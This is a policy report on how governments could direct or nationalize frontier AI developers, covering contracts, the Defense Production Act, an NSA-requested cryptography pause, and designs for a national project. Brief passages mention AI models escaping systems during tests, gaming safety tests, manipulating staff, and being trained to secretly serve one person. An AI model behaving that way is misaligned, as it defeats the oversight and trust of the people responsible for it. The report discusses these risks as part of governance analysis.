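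In a milestone contract, the state names a result and pays in installments as the company reaches agreed steps toward it. NASA began using such agreements in 2006 to get private spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It paid SpaceX $396 million. When a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise its share of private money, NASA ended that agreement after paying $32 million. The companies chose their own methods, so NASA influenced the work mainly through its choice of milestones. For an AI developer, a milestone could be a high score on a test of ability, which would reward speed, or proof that a safeguard withstands attack.

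A state can also own a laboratory and hire a contractor to run it. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, the government owns the buildings and computers, while a company formed by two university systems and the research organization Battelle employs the scientists. Officials approve the work program and grade the contractor each year. A government could build a frontier model this way without taking over a developer, but it would have to compete with developers for researchers.

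In a joint program, each side supplies something the other lacks. In 2025, Anthropic and the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons built a classifier that detects attempts to get help with making such weapons. Anthropic had the model and the engineers, but it could hardly have built the classifier without the agency, which knew which questions were dangerous. The classifier was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

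### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order called for a platform that links the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models. Officials had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December 2025, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to take part.

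The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it provided no money of its own. That December, the department announced a first round of funding of more than $320 million. Anthropic spent about that much every six days on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026.

The mission mostly uses models that developers have already trained. The order calls for new "scientific foundation models," which learn from measurements and simulations, but it does not specify which general-purpose model any company should train next. That could change as the laboratories get bigger computers. In October 2025, the department and Nvidia announced a computer for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 advanced chips, enough to train a large general-purpose model.

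### Is there a secret frontier model?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track with its own data and rules. The Cairo Review also expects classified development, as part of its third stage. The public record shows agencies running versions of commercial models, such as Claude Gov, on classified networks, but no known public document describes an American military program that trains a frontier model from scratch.

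A secret program could exist without leaving a public document, but the cost makes one unlikely. Matching Anthropic's research computing would cost about $19 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the United States requested for all its intelligence work in fiscal 2026, and buying the chips and power would be hard to hide. Retraining a commercial model on secret data is a more plausible classified project because it would be far cheaper and easier to conceal.

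### The parts of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War. Three of its seven original sets of powers survive. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the president cannot use the law to seize a developer.

| Part of the law | What the president can do | Possible use with an AI developer |
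|---|---|---|
| Title I: priorities | Put a government order ahead of other customers' orders | Serve agencies first when computing is scarce |
| Title I: compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept a contract, or direct where goods and services go | Demand a model on new terms, or move chips to other work |
| Title III: production finance | Offer loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies | Pay for chip or power equipment |
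| Title VII: information | Require companies to report | Learn about training runs and safety tests |
| Title VII: voluntary agreements | Let competitors cooperate with a defense against antitrust claims | Coordinate on security or pace |

Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software. Production finance is usually small by the standards of frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since fiscal 2020, of which $10 billion was for the pandemic. The fund that makes these payments can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next, about what Anthropic spends on research computing in two weeks.

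The 2023 reporting order that Trump revoked relied on the DPA's information power. A later president could issue a similar order without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force.

The voluntary agreements matter most for a slowdown. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Companies can then negotiate under government supervision, and the attorney general must conclude that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A company later sued for carrying out the agreement can use it as a defense. Emergency officials set up such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. Trump made a finding in the same words in a June 11, 2026 memorandum about the defense industry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

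Developers could use the same procedure to slow down together, if officials accepted that a slower pace served national defense. This would be legally much safer than the public statements that led to the September lawsuit. However, the government would control the terms, and officials who wanted a faster pace could refuse to sponsor the agreement.

Most of the law's powers were due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date from September 30. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers had lapsed at least twice in the previous 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

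A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years and limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The limit would still leave the president discretion over when to use Title I, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

### What the law could make Anthropic do

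Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, during a dispute over the limits in the company's Pentagon contract. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that how the law applies depends on exactly what the government demands.

The government could most easily defend a demand for faster access to the Claude that everyone else uses. It is less clear whether it could demand the same model without the contract's limits. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, and that the law lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a product it does not sell. The regulations let companies reject an order for something they do not supply, unless the Commerce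 Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

An order to retrain Claude so that it refused less would have a much weaker legal basis, because the retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that if Congress had wanted companies to make things they do not normally sell, it would have said so clearly. The government could answer that the law's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But judges have recently been skeptical of claims to large powers under vague laws, and the Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

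Anthropic could also cite a 2016 ruling in which a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, though the government relied in that case on an older law that gave it less explicit power than the DPA does. Anthropic could claim, too, that training choices are a form of speech, so forced retraining would make it express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

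The case never got that far because the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and chose the supply-chain designation instead, as Lawfare reported. Rozenshtein had warned that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties, so most would probably comply under protest and sue. Anthropic refused before any order arrived, which suggests that the threat is weaker against a developer that can afford to lose the government's business.

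The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the threat as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That gives too much weight to an order Hegseth never issued, especially since the June export controls took a model away from all its users. But they correctly identified that the threat was new in addressing how a developer builds a model, whereas a reporting rule requires the developer to tell officials what it has built.

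Trump has since suggested using the law to restrain AI. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), he said in September that the DPA and other existing laws already gave him enough power to deal with AI threats, though experts warned that nobody had tested the DPA on frontier models. A priority order is a poor tool for this because it speeds up a job. The allocation power might work better, since an official could interrupt a training run by sending a developer's chips to other tasks. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, and a court might doubt that Congress meant a law about production to let the president stop production.

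### The cryptography pause

The clearest case of a state directing frontier research in 2026 was an attempt to hold it back. VandeHei writes that the administration and the developers had been privately discussing encryption since the summer. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News and based on two unnamed sources, says that Anthropic has been holding back such work since October and that Google nearly halted its own cryptography research in November. The sources said that OpenAI had also paused, and that all three companies did so at the NSA's request.

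The companies did not mention the pause in their public account. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, working on its own, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery during tests of models they had not released. The newer federal standards, known as post-quantum because they are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not have these flaws. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

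The two companies said they had reported the findings promptly, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will cover the models their own staff use. Delaying a public release does not restrict that internal use.

The statement also mildly objected to the NSA's approach. The companies argued that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman was more accommodating the next day, saying on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

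The NSA is now considering permanent rules. Geo News reports that people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency might get the first look at any significant finding. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances are normal for government work but rarely required for theoretical science. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results.

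Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign developers can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His objection defeats the case for a permanent ban but is weaker against a short pause. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If others do the same, a discovery made after the move will do less damage than one made before it. A pause also leaves less for spies to steal, and fear of Chinese theft was one reason for the request.

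The pause also hinders defenders, because the same research could reveal whether the new standards have flaws of their own. It is better to find those flaws before every bank has adopted the standards.

How much of its lead the United States gave up depends on how far behind China is. By December, the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. One of Reuters' sources noted estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 90 days, which would make two months about two-thirds of the lead. If Dario Amodei is right that the gap is usually six to twelve months, two months is between a sixth and a third of it. Both estimates describe AI in general, and China's position in code-breaking could be quite different.

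### Operation Warp Speed

Unlike the pause, which reduced one danger by giving up speed, Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine program, gained speed by spending money. A company normally waits for the results of a large trial before paying to manufacture a vaccine in bulk, because a failed trial makes the stock worthless. In 2020 the government paid several companies to manufacture while their trials were still running.

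In August 2020, the US government agreed to pay Moderna up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses, two weeks after the company's 30,000-person trial began. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 18. The government had also promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, but the FDA never authorized its vaccine. Pfizer, by contrast, would get $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if the FDA authorized its vaccine, so Pfizer bore the financial risk of failure.

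Suppose a trial takes six months, manufacturing takes another six and costs $1 billion, and half of all vaccines fail. The risks in the last row are also invented for illustration.

| | Manufacture after the trial | Manufacture during the trial | Cut the trial to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until the vaccine is ready | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Average spending on failed vaccines | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0 |
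| Chance that an unsafe vaccine passes | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Early manufacturing saves six months without changing the trial, at an average cost of $500 million. Shortening the trial saves only three months, and patients take the extra risk.

In practice, the program did not fully separate the two risks. The FDA accepted about two months of follow-up for emergency authorization, less than it expects for full approval. A trial can also miss rare harms. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine trial included about 44,000 people, but in April 2021 officials paused use of the vaccine after six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients.

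### Could AI separate the two risks?

A state can copy part of this method with AI. While independent testers are still examining a model, the state could pay for the chips that will serve it, so that a long test delays the launch less. It could offer the developer a contract that, like Pfizer's, pays only if the product passes. It could also compensate the developer for waiting. Anthropic took in about $3.8 billion every 30 days in the second quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise sales by 10 percent, a 30-day test would cost the company about $380 million in lost revenue. That is a large sum for a testing agency but small compared with what the government spent on vaccines.

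The method works less well before a model is finished. Even before release, a trained model can leak, break into other systems during a test or help build its successor, whereas a stored vaccine does nothing until someone injects it. The chips a state bought for a failed model can also train the next one, while the doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. Public money for computing could therefore speed up the dangerous work as well as the launch.

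There is also no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe. The vaccine companies had to show that fewer vaccinated than unvaccinated people fell ill, and the FDA could count the cases. But an AI model can pass a safety test and misbehave later, and a contract that paid for passing would give the developer a reason to train for the test.

The safest early purchases are those that help even if the feared model is never built. Replacing weak encryption is a good example. It costs money now, but it does not make anyone's model more capable.

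### Direction and the race

A company largely sets its own pace under a milestone contract, while a priority order lets the state decide which job comes first. In cryptography, the NSA effectively decided whether the work continued, though the developers kept improving their models in other fields.

The companies gave up little by agreeing, because few customers buy an AI model to break codes and the leading American rivals paused as well. A request to stop work on a profitable ability, such as writing software, would test the government's influence much more. The NSA had far more to lose, since a hostile state that could break American encryption could read government secrets. Fear of this led the NSA to choose restraint while it thought the main danger was theft. If it came to believe that China was about to develop this ability by itself, the same fear could lead it to order the work to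 resume in secret and as fast as possible.

The public would bear most of the harm from broken encryption, through banks, hospitals and private messages. Officials have a political reason to prevent that harm, but voters cannot judge a decision they do not know about, and the pause stayed secret for weeks. The first look the NSA wants would also let the agency use a weakness for spying instead of having it repaired.

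A foreign government had no reason to slow down in response to a pause it could not see. Now that the pause is public, that government may suspect that the NSA has taken over the research itself. The Genesis Mission is more openly competitive. Trump's order describes a race for global technology dominance, which a rival could cite as a reason to fund a similar program. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing could come to see every tie between Washington and a developer as part of an effort to contain China. A joint program to build safeguards would look less threatening if the two sides published what they had built.

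## Nationalization and a single national project

A state that directs one part of a developer's research still has to bargain with the company over everything else. Nationalization would end most of that bargaining, because officials would own the company or at least run it. But people use the word for several plans, and a good argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

### Four designs

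The government could buy a developer that was failing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) recommended this for both companies. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator behind the 50 percent bill.) Under their plan, the research staff would work as a national laboratory, and the data centers would operate like a public electricity or water utility.

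In an emergency, the government could seize a developer and run it for a while without taking the shares, as it did with the railroads during the First World War.

A government could also merge the leading developers' most advanced work into one national project while the companies stayed formally private. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He imagined a joint venture between the developers, the cloud companies and the government. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* nevertheless calls this "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history." That reasonably describes the effect, even if no shares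 change hands.

An allied partnership would bring in other democracies. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would be partners, and the US government would make the main decisions.

| Design | Who owns the developers | American rivals left | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a failing developer | The state owns that one | All the healthy ones | The developer has to fail first |
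| Emergency seizure | Private shareholders, while the state runs the company | Any that the state does not seize | The president needs authority from Congress |
| Merged national project | Private shareholders | None at the frontier | Companies and staff have to cooperate |
| Allied partnership | Private shareholders | None at the frontier, once it is complete | Several governments have to agree |

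### The legal route

Congress could nationalize a developer by passing a law. It has done something similar with failing companies. In 1976 Conrail, a company that Congress had created, took over the lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt railroads. The government sold Conrail to the public in 1987.

A president who acted without Congress would face the precedent of the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that he had no power to do so. Truman had not relied on any statute, and five years earlier Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. In a concurring opinion that still guides the courts, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest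 when he acts against the will of Congress.

That reasoning would weaken a president's case for seizing a developer today, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. An older power survives in the 1948 conscription law, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a mandatory order for military "articles or materials." It is unclear whether a trained model counts as either.

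Officials could instead monopolize the necessary chips. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a literal reading of the Defense Production Act appears to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

### The price, and the people

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, usually the market value at the time. Buying Anthropic at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at its March 2026 value of $852 billion would cost $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also inherit Anthropic's cash and its huge computing bills. Google DeepMind has no market price of its own, so the government would first have to separate it from Google.

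In 2024, Belfield expected nationalization to cost trillions, and thought that taking the companies without paying would meet strong legal and political opposition. Technology companies made up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and much of that value depended on AI. Seizing developers at a low price could therefore damage the pensions of people who had never bought shares in them.

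Running a company temporarily would cost the government less than buying it, but it would still have to compensate the owners. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award to a coal company for losses it suffered while the government controlled its mine. When the government took control of the railroads in 1917, it based the owners' compensation on the railroads' average earnings in earlier years. Anthropic has grown so fast that its past earnings would be a poor guide, and the company and the government would probably argue about the sum for years.

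Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of this cost by waiting for a crash. They argue that a new model loses its value within months, and that Chinese and open-source competitors give away models almost as good. Investors might therefore conclude that the leading developers will never make lasting profits. So far the market has gone the other way. Three months after their essay, Anthropic's listing was the largest on record. They may still be right, but their plan doesn't help a government that wants to control a developer while it is thriving.

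The government can take a developer's chips and model weights, but short of a draft it cannot make researchers stay, and money would not guarantee that they do. OpenAI's employees showed how much this matters in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

A state project would also be a less pleasant place to work, with windowless rooms and travel rules like those in the level 5 draft. Belfield adds that vetting could cover finances, drug use and sex lives. Schneier and Sanders would also cut salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. Most civil-service salaries are capped at just under $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. The pay cut seems unwise because, as Schneier and Sanders themselves point out, models go out of date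 within months, so a developer that lost its best researchers would soon have little worth owning. It is also unnecessary, because contractors employ most of the scientists at the national laboratories and can pay them more than the civil service does.

### The case for a takeover

Most supporters of a national project begin with the risk that AI secrets will be stolen. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "in the next 12-24 months," as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026 with no publicly known case of such a leak, though a successful theft might well have stayed secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that all the frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," and concludes that the present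 arrangement cannot continue. It also acknowledges that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

Even if the warnings are right, the state could help or require each developer to reach a high level of security instead of merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, argues that a single project would probably be harder to steal from but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project might even have more buildings and people to protect than the separate companies had.

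A better argument for a single national project is that it could apply the same safety limits to all frontier work without losing ground to another American company. Each company now decides for itself which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause, and competition tempts it to set the limit high. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead.

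A government running a single national project would not necessarily choose strict limits. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest priority for their supplies, so the companies would have kept their existing owners. An official who adopted this plan would have a single safety policy but would also be under instructions to move quickly.

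Supporters of public ownership also appeal to legitimacy. Unelected chief executives can make decisions that affect everyone, and Belfield doubts that the public will accept this once AI becomes powerful enough. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. They also want to end duplicate training runs, in which each company spends heavily to build much the same thing. Because they want public developers to pursue useful products instead of AGI, their plan could also reduce the pressure on developers. It is almost the opposite of the commission's plan, although both would give the state a leading role.

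### The case against a single project

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumption behind a national race and argue that it makes the race too dangerous to run. The assumption is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to be able to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons. (Katzke also co-wrote the paper on soft nationalization.)

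If that is true, a rival has a reason to stop the project before it finishes, perhaps by force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide the project. This would be hard, because a rival could watch its power use, chip purchases and researchers.
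- The rival might expect to win. But this requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

A single project makes an attack more tempting because it concentrates the work in fewer places. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is another target. Hadshar and Davidson mention that China might blockade the island to slow an American project, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

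Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. A state that launched a national project would persuade the other that it almost certainly won't hold back.

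The result depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, each state would do better to race whatever the other did. Supporters of a national race probably have a number like 12 in mind. Katzke and Futerman reply that victory is worth much less than it seems, because the winner might lose control of its AI, or the AI might destroy American democracy. Their argument is stronger against people who want a project for military dominance than against those who want one only to prevent theft and enforce safety rules, although a foreign government might not believe that the project's aims were so limited.

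Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, outside experts can notice if one developer is hiding a dangerous ability or has trained a model to secretly serve one person. Competition also gives each developer a reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society gets to use them. A single project would lack both checks and be closer to the president. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. Hadshar and Davidson call their conclusion very uncertain, and say that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

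US officials often compare AI to the atomic bomb, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes how such comparisons steer policy but finds one parallel useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can also make decisions alone that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power over nuclear weapons. A national project could also give the president the final say over frontier AI, which would put power now held by several company heads in the hands of one person.

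The comparison fails once a model is ready, because the state keeps its bombs but developers sell their models to the public, and much of the harm would come from how people use them. Unlike the bomb project, a national AI project would therefore have to decide which companies, hospitals and foreign customers could use its models.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to every kind of government ownership. Like the American Action Forum, it fears favoritism, and it points out that the Trump administration has already used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The same pressure on an AI developer could affect what a model tells people about the government, a serious risk to free speech that has no close equivalent in steel. R Street's objection that nationalization would slow innovation is less persuasive as an argument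 about safety, since some supporters want frontier AI to develop more slowly.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with light regulation of private developers. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. By its ratings, a government that chose a national project would trade a lower risk of misuse (low instead of high) for higher risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule (high instead of medium). These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who would prefer an international halt.

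### Does merging end the race?

A merger removes American rivals but not foreign ones. Teams inside the project might still compete for chips and credit, but they could not take each other's customers. In the earlier example from *Racing to the Precipice*, merging companies into two hostile national projects could leave the risk of disaster unchanged or raise it. Whether a real merger would help depends on how far the project was ahead of foreign rivals and how much of that lead it used for safety work.

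Suppose the best American developer is two months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of China. The leader can slow down only until its closest rival catches up. The table uses invented numbers to show how much time each arrangement would leave for extra safety work.

| Arrangement | Lead over the closest rival | Share spent on safety | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 2 months | Half | 1 month |
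| Merged project, China does not react | 9 months | Half | 4.5 months |
| Merged project, China speeds up | 4 months | Half | 2 months |
| Merged project, leaders determined to stay ahead | 9 months | A tenth | 0.9 months |
| Separate companies under one binding rule | 9 months | Half | 4.5 months |

The merged project does best if China does not react and the leaders are willing to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson doubt both conditions. They expect China would probably respond by combining its own developers and trying harder to steal American model weights. A project that politicians had created to beat China would also be harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a long lead.

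It is also unclear whether a merger would increase the lead. Combining all the chips would allow larger training runs, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could offset the gain. Competition sometimes improves safety too, because companies examine each other's models and publish research to look responsible.

The last row of the table gives the strongest objection to a merger. A law that bound every American developer to the same pauses could provide as much time as a successful national project, without putting all the power in one place. The case for merging depends on whether the government could enforce such a law. If companies could hide training runs or lobby for exemptions, direct control might be the only way to make them slow down. But a government that couldn't enforce a law on five companies might not run a frontier developer well either.

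### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, without arguing for or against one. The proposal's most important feature is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to forbid the project's next step. The project's staff would have to present a safety case before pretraining, after pretraining, before using the model themselves, and before giving it access to more systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Approval would take more than a simple majority of the board.

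Stopping a training run would be much easier than continuing one. Ideally, any member of the technical staff could halt a run by contacting a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The president could also order a halt. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to resume. Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

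The project would separate some roles to prevent conflicts of interest. One team would estimate the risk while others decided what to do about it. A separate office would track Chinese progress, because people who want to build AGI quickly have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is. The project would also limit how much its own models could speed up research, because if AI made the work thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to check it.

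Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more advanced than today's. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Pausing is right if the danger is real, but it would be hard for a government that had promised to win. To avoid a pause, the president might appoint board members more willing to let the project continue, or Congress might change the law. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks, and they have not seen a convincing answer. The rules would be most likely to hold if Congress passed them before the project had built anything that gave it such power. Congress could also apply most of them to private developers.

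### The allied partnership

Belfield hopes to keep the benefits of one project while making it less threatening to other countries. The members would be the United States and allies such as Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project, commit money and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
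2. The partnership builds a data center, trains a frontier model and tests it throughout. Users in the member countries get access through the partnership or through licensed companies.
3. If the pilot works, the members pay for a larger data center and a new model, and decide again after each generation.
4. Chipmakers sell their most advanced chips first, or only, to the partnership. Private developers join it or work with smaller models and older chips.
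5. The partnership negotiates with adversaries, and could become the main site for monitoring an arms-control agreement.

The Joint Strike Fighter program, through which the United States and its allies developed the F-35, is one model for such a project. Allies would contribute money and industry, and Washington would consult them but make the decisions. The allies could still object or withdraw, and if several governments were watching, a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack with the project's AI. Belfield thinks this would make an adversary less afraid.

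Belfield ranked the partnership against private developers and a purely national project, with 1 as the best place:

| Quality | Private developers | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

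Belfield ranks the national project worst on misuse, although Barnett and Scher gave it a low risk. These assessments could both be right, because Barnett and Scher were thinking of terrorists and other outsiders who might obtain a model, while Belfield was thinking of a government that might use one against its own citizens.

Events since 2024 have weakened part of the case for the partnership. Belfield expected training to become too expensive for almost any company, so governments would need to pool their money. Anthropic has since raised and committed sums on that scale by itself. The allies' chipmaking is still a valuable contribution, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes the chips. But the allies have had less reason to trust the US government since June 2026, when their citizens were among those it cut off from Fable 5.

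A more commercial arrangement might attract them. In a discussion of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Hadshar considers Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A similar AGI project would treat AGI as infrastructure that members pay for and use, rather than as a weapon. Forethought says the series is unfinished and that it does not plan to continue it, and no government is known to have adopted either plan.

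### What a takeover would do to the race

If the government bought one failing developer, the remaining companies would still determine how fast AI advances. If it merged developers into a single national project, the government would control that pace and make the training decisions that developers now make alone. In an allied partnership, Washington would keep that power but would have to explain its decisions to governments that could leave.

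Officials who had merged the developers to beat China would have much more to lose from falling behind than a company does. They would fear for the country's security and have to explain why a successful industry fell behind after they took it over. Schneier and Sanders's public laboratory would face less of this pressure, as long as Congress judged it by its usefulness.

If a national project caused a disaster, the public would bear the harm, as it would with a private developer, but victims might find it harder to get compensation because American law shields the government from many lawsuits over policy decisions. The project would also have no private lenders or insurers asking about its precautions, and secrecy could protect the officials responsible for a disaster.

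Foreign governments would be more likely to respond to a merged national project than to any other form of state involvement. They could dismiss a contract or a loan as ordinary industrial policy, but a secret government project to build superintelligence would look like preparation for war. A government that bought a bankrupt developer and ran it as a public utility would not necessarily alarm them, particularly if the utility published its models. A partnership among allied countries might reassure Beijing if it shared its safety tests and the timing of its training runs, but it might also look like a military alliance with most of the world's best chips.

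## How states have traded safety for speed in technologies they ran

A government that took over the leading AI developers would answer to voters for any disaster, which is one reason to expect it to take fewer risks than a company. Governments' record of running dangerous technologies only partly supports this expectation. The best-known cases come from the American nuclear program, which combined state ownership, secrecy and fear of a foreign rival, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the harm. Ordinary power plants and water utilities are a better test of the effect of state ownership, because they are neither secret nor part of a race.

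### Public and private owners under the same rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities subject to the same American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as facility size, earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

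| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violation | 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | Slightly less likely, but not statistically significant |

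The differences in compliance are modest. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added about one percentage point to that rate. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the federal clean-air data, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

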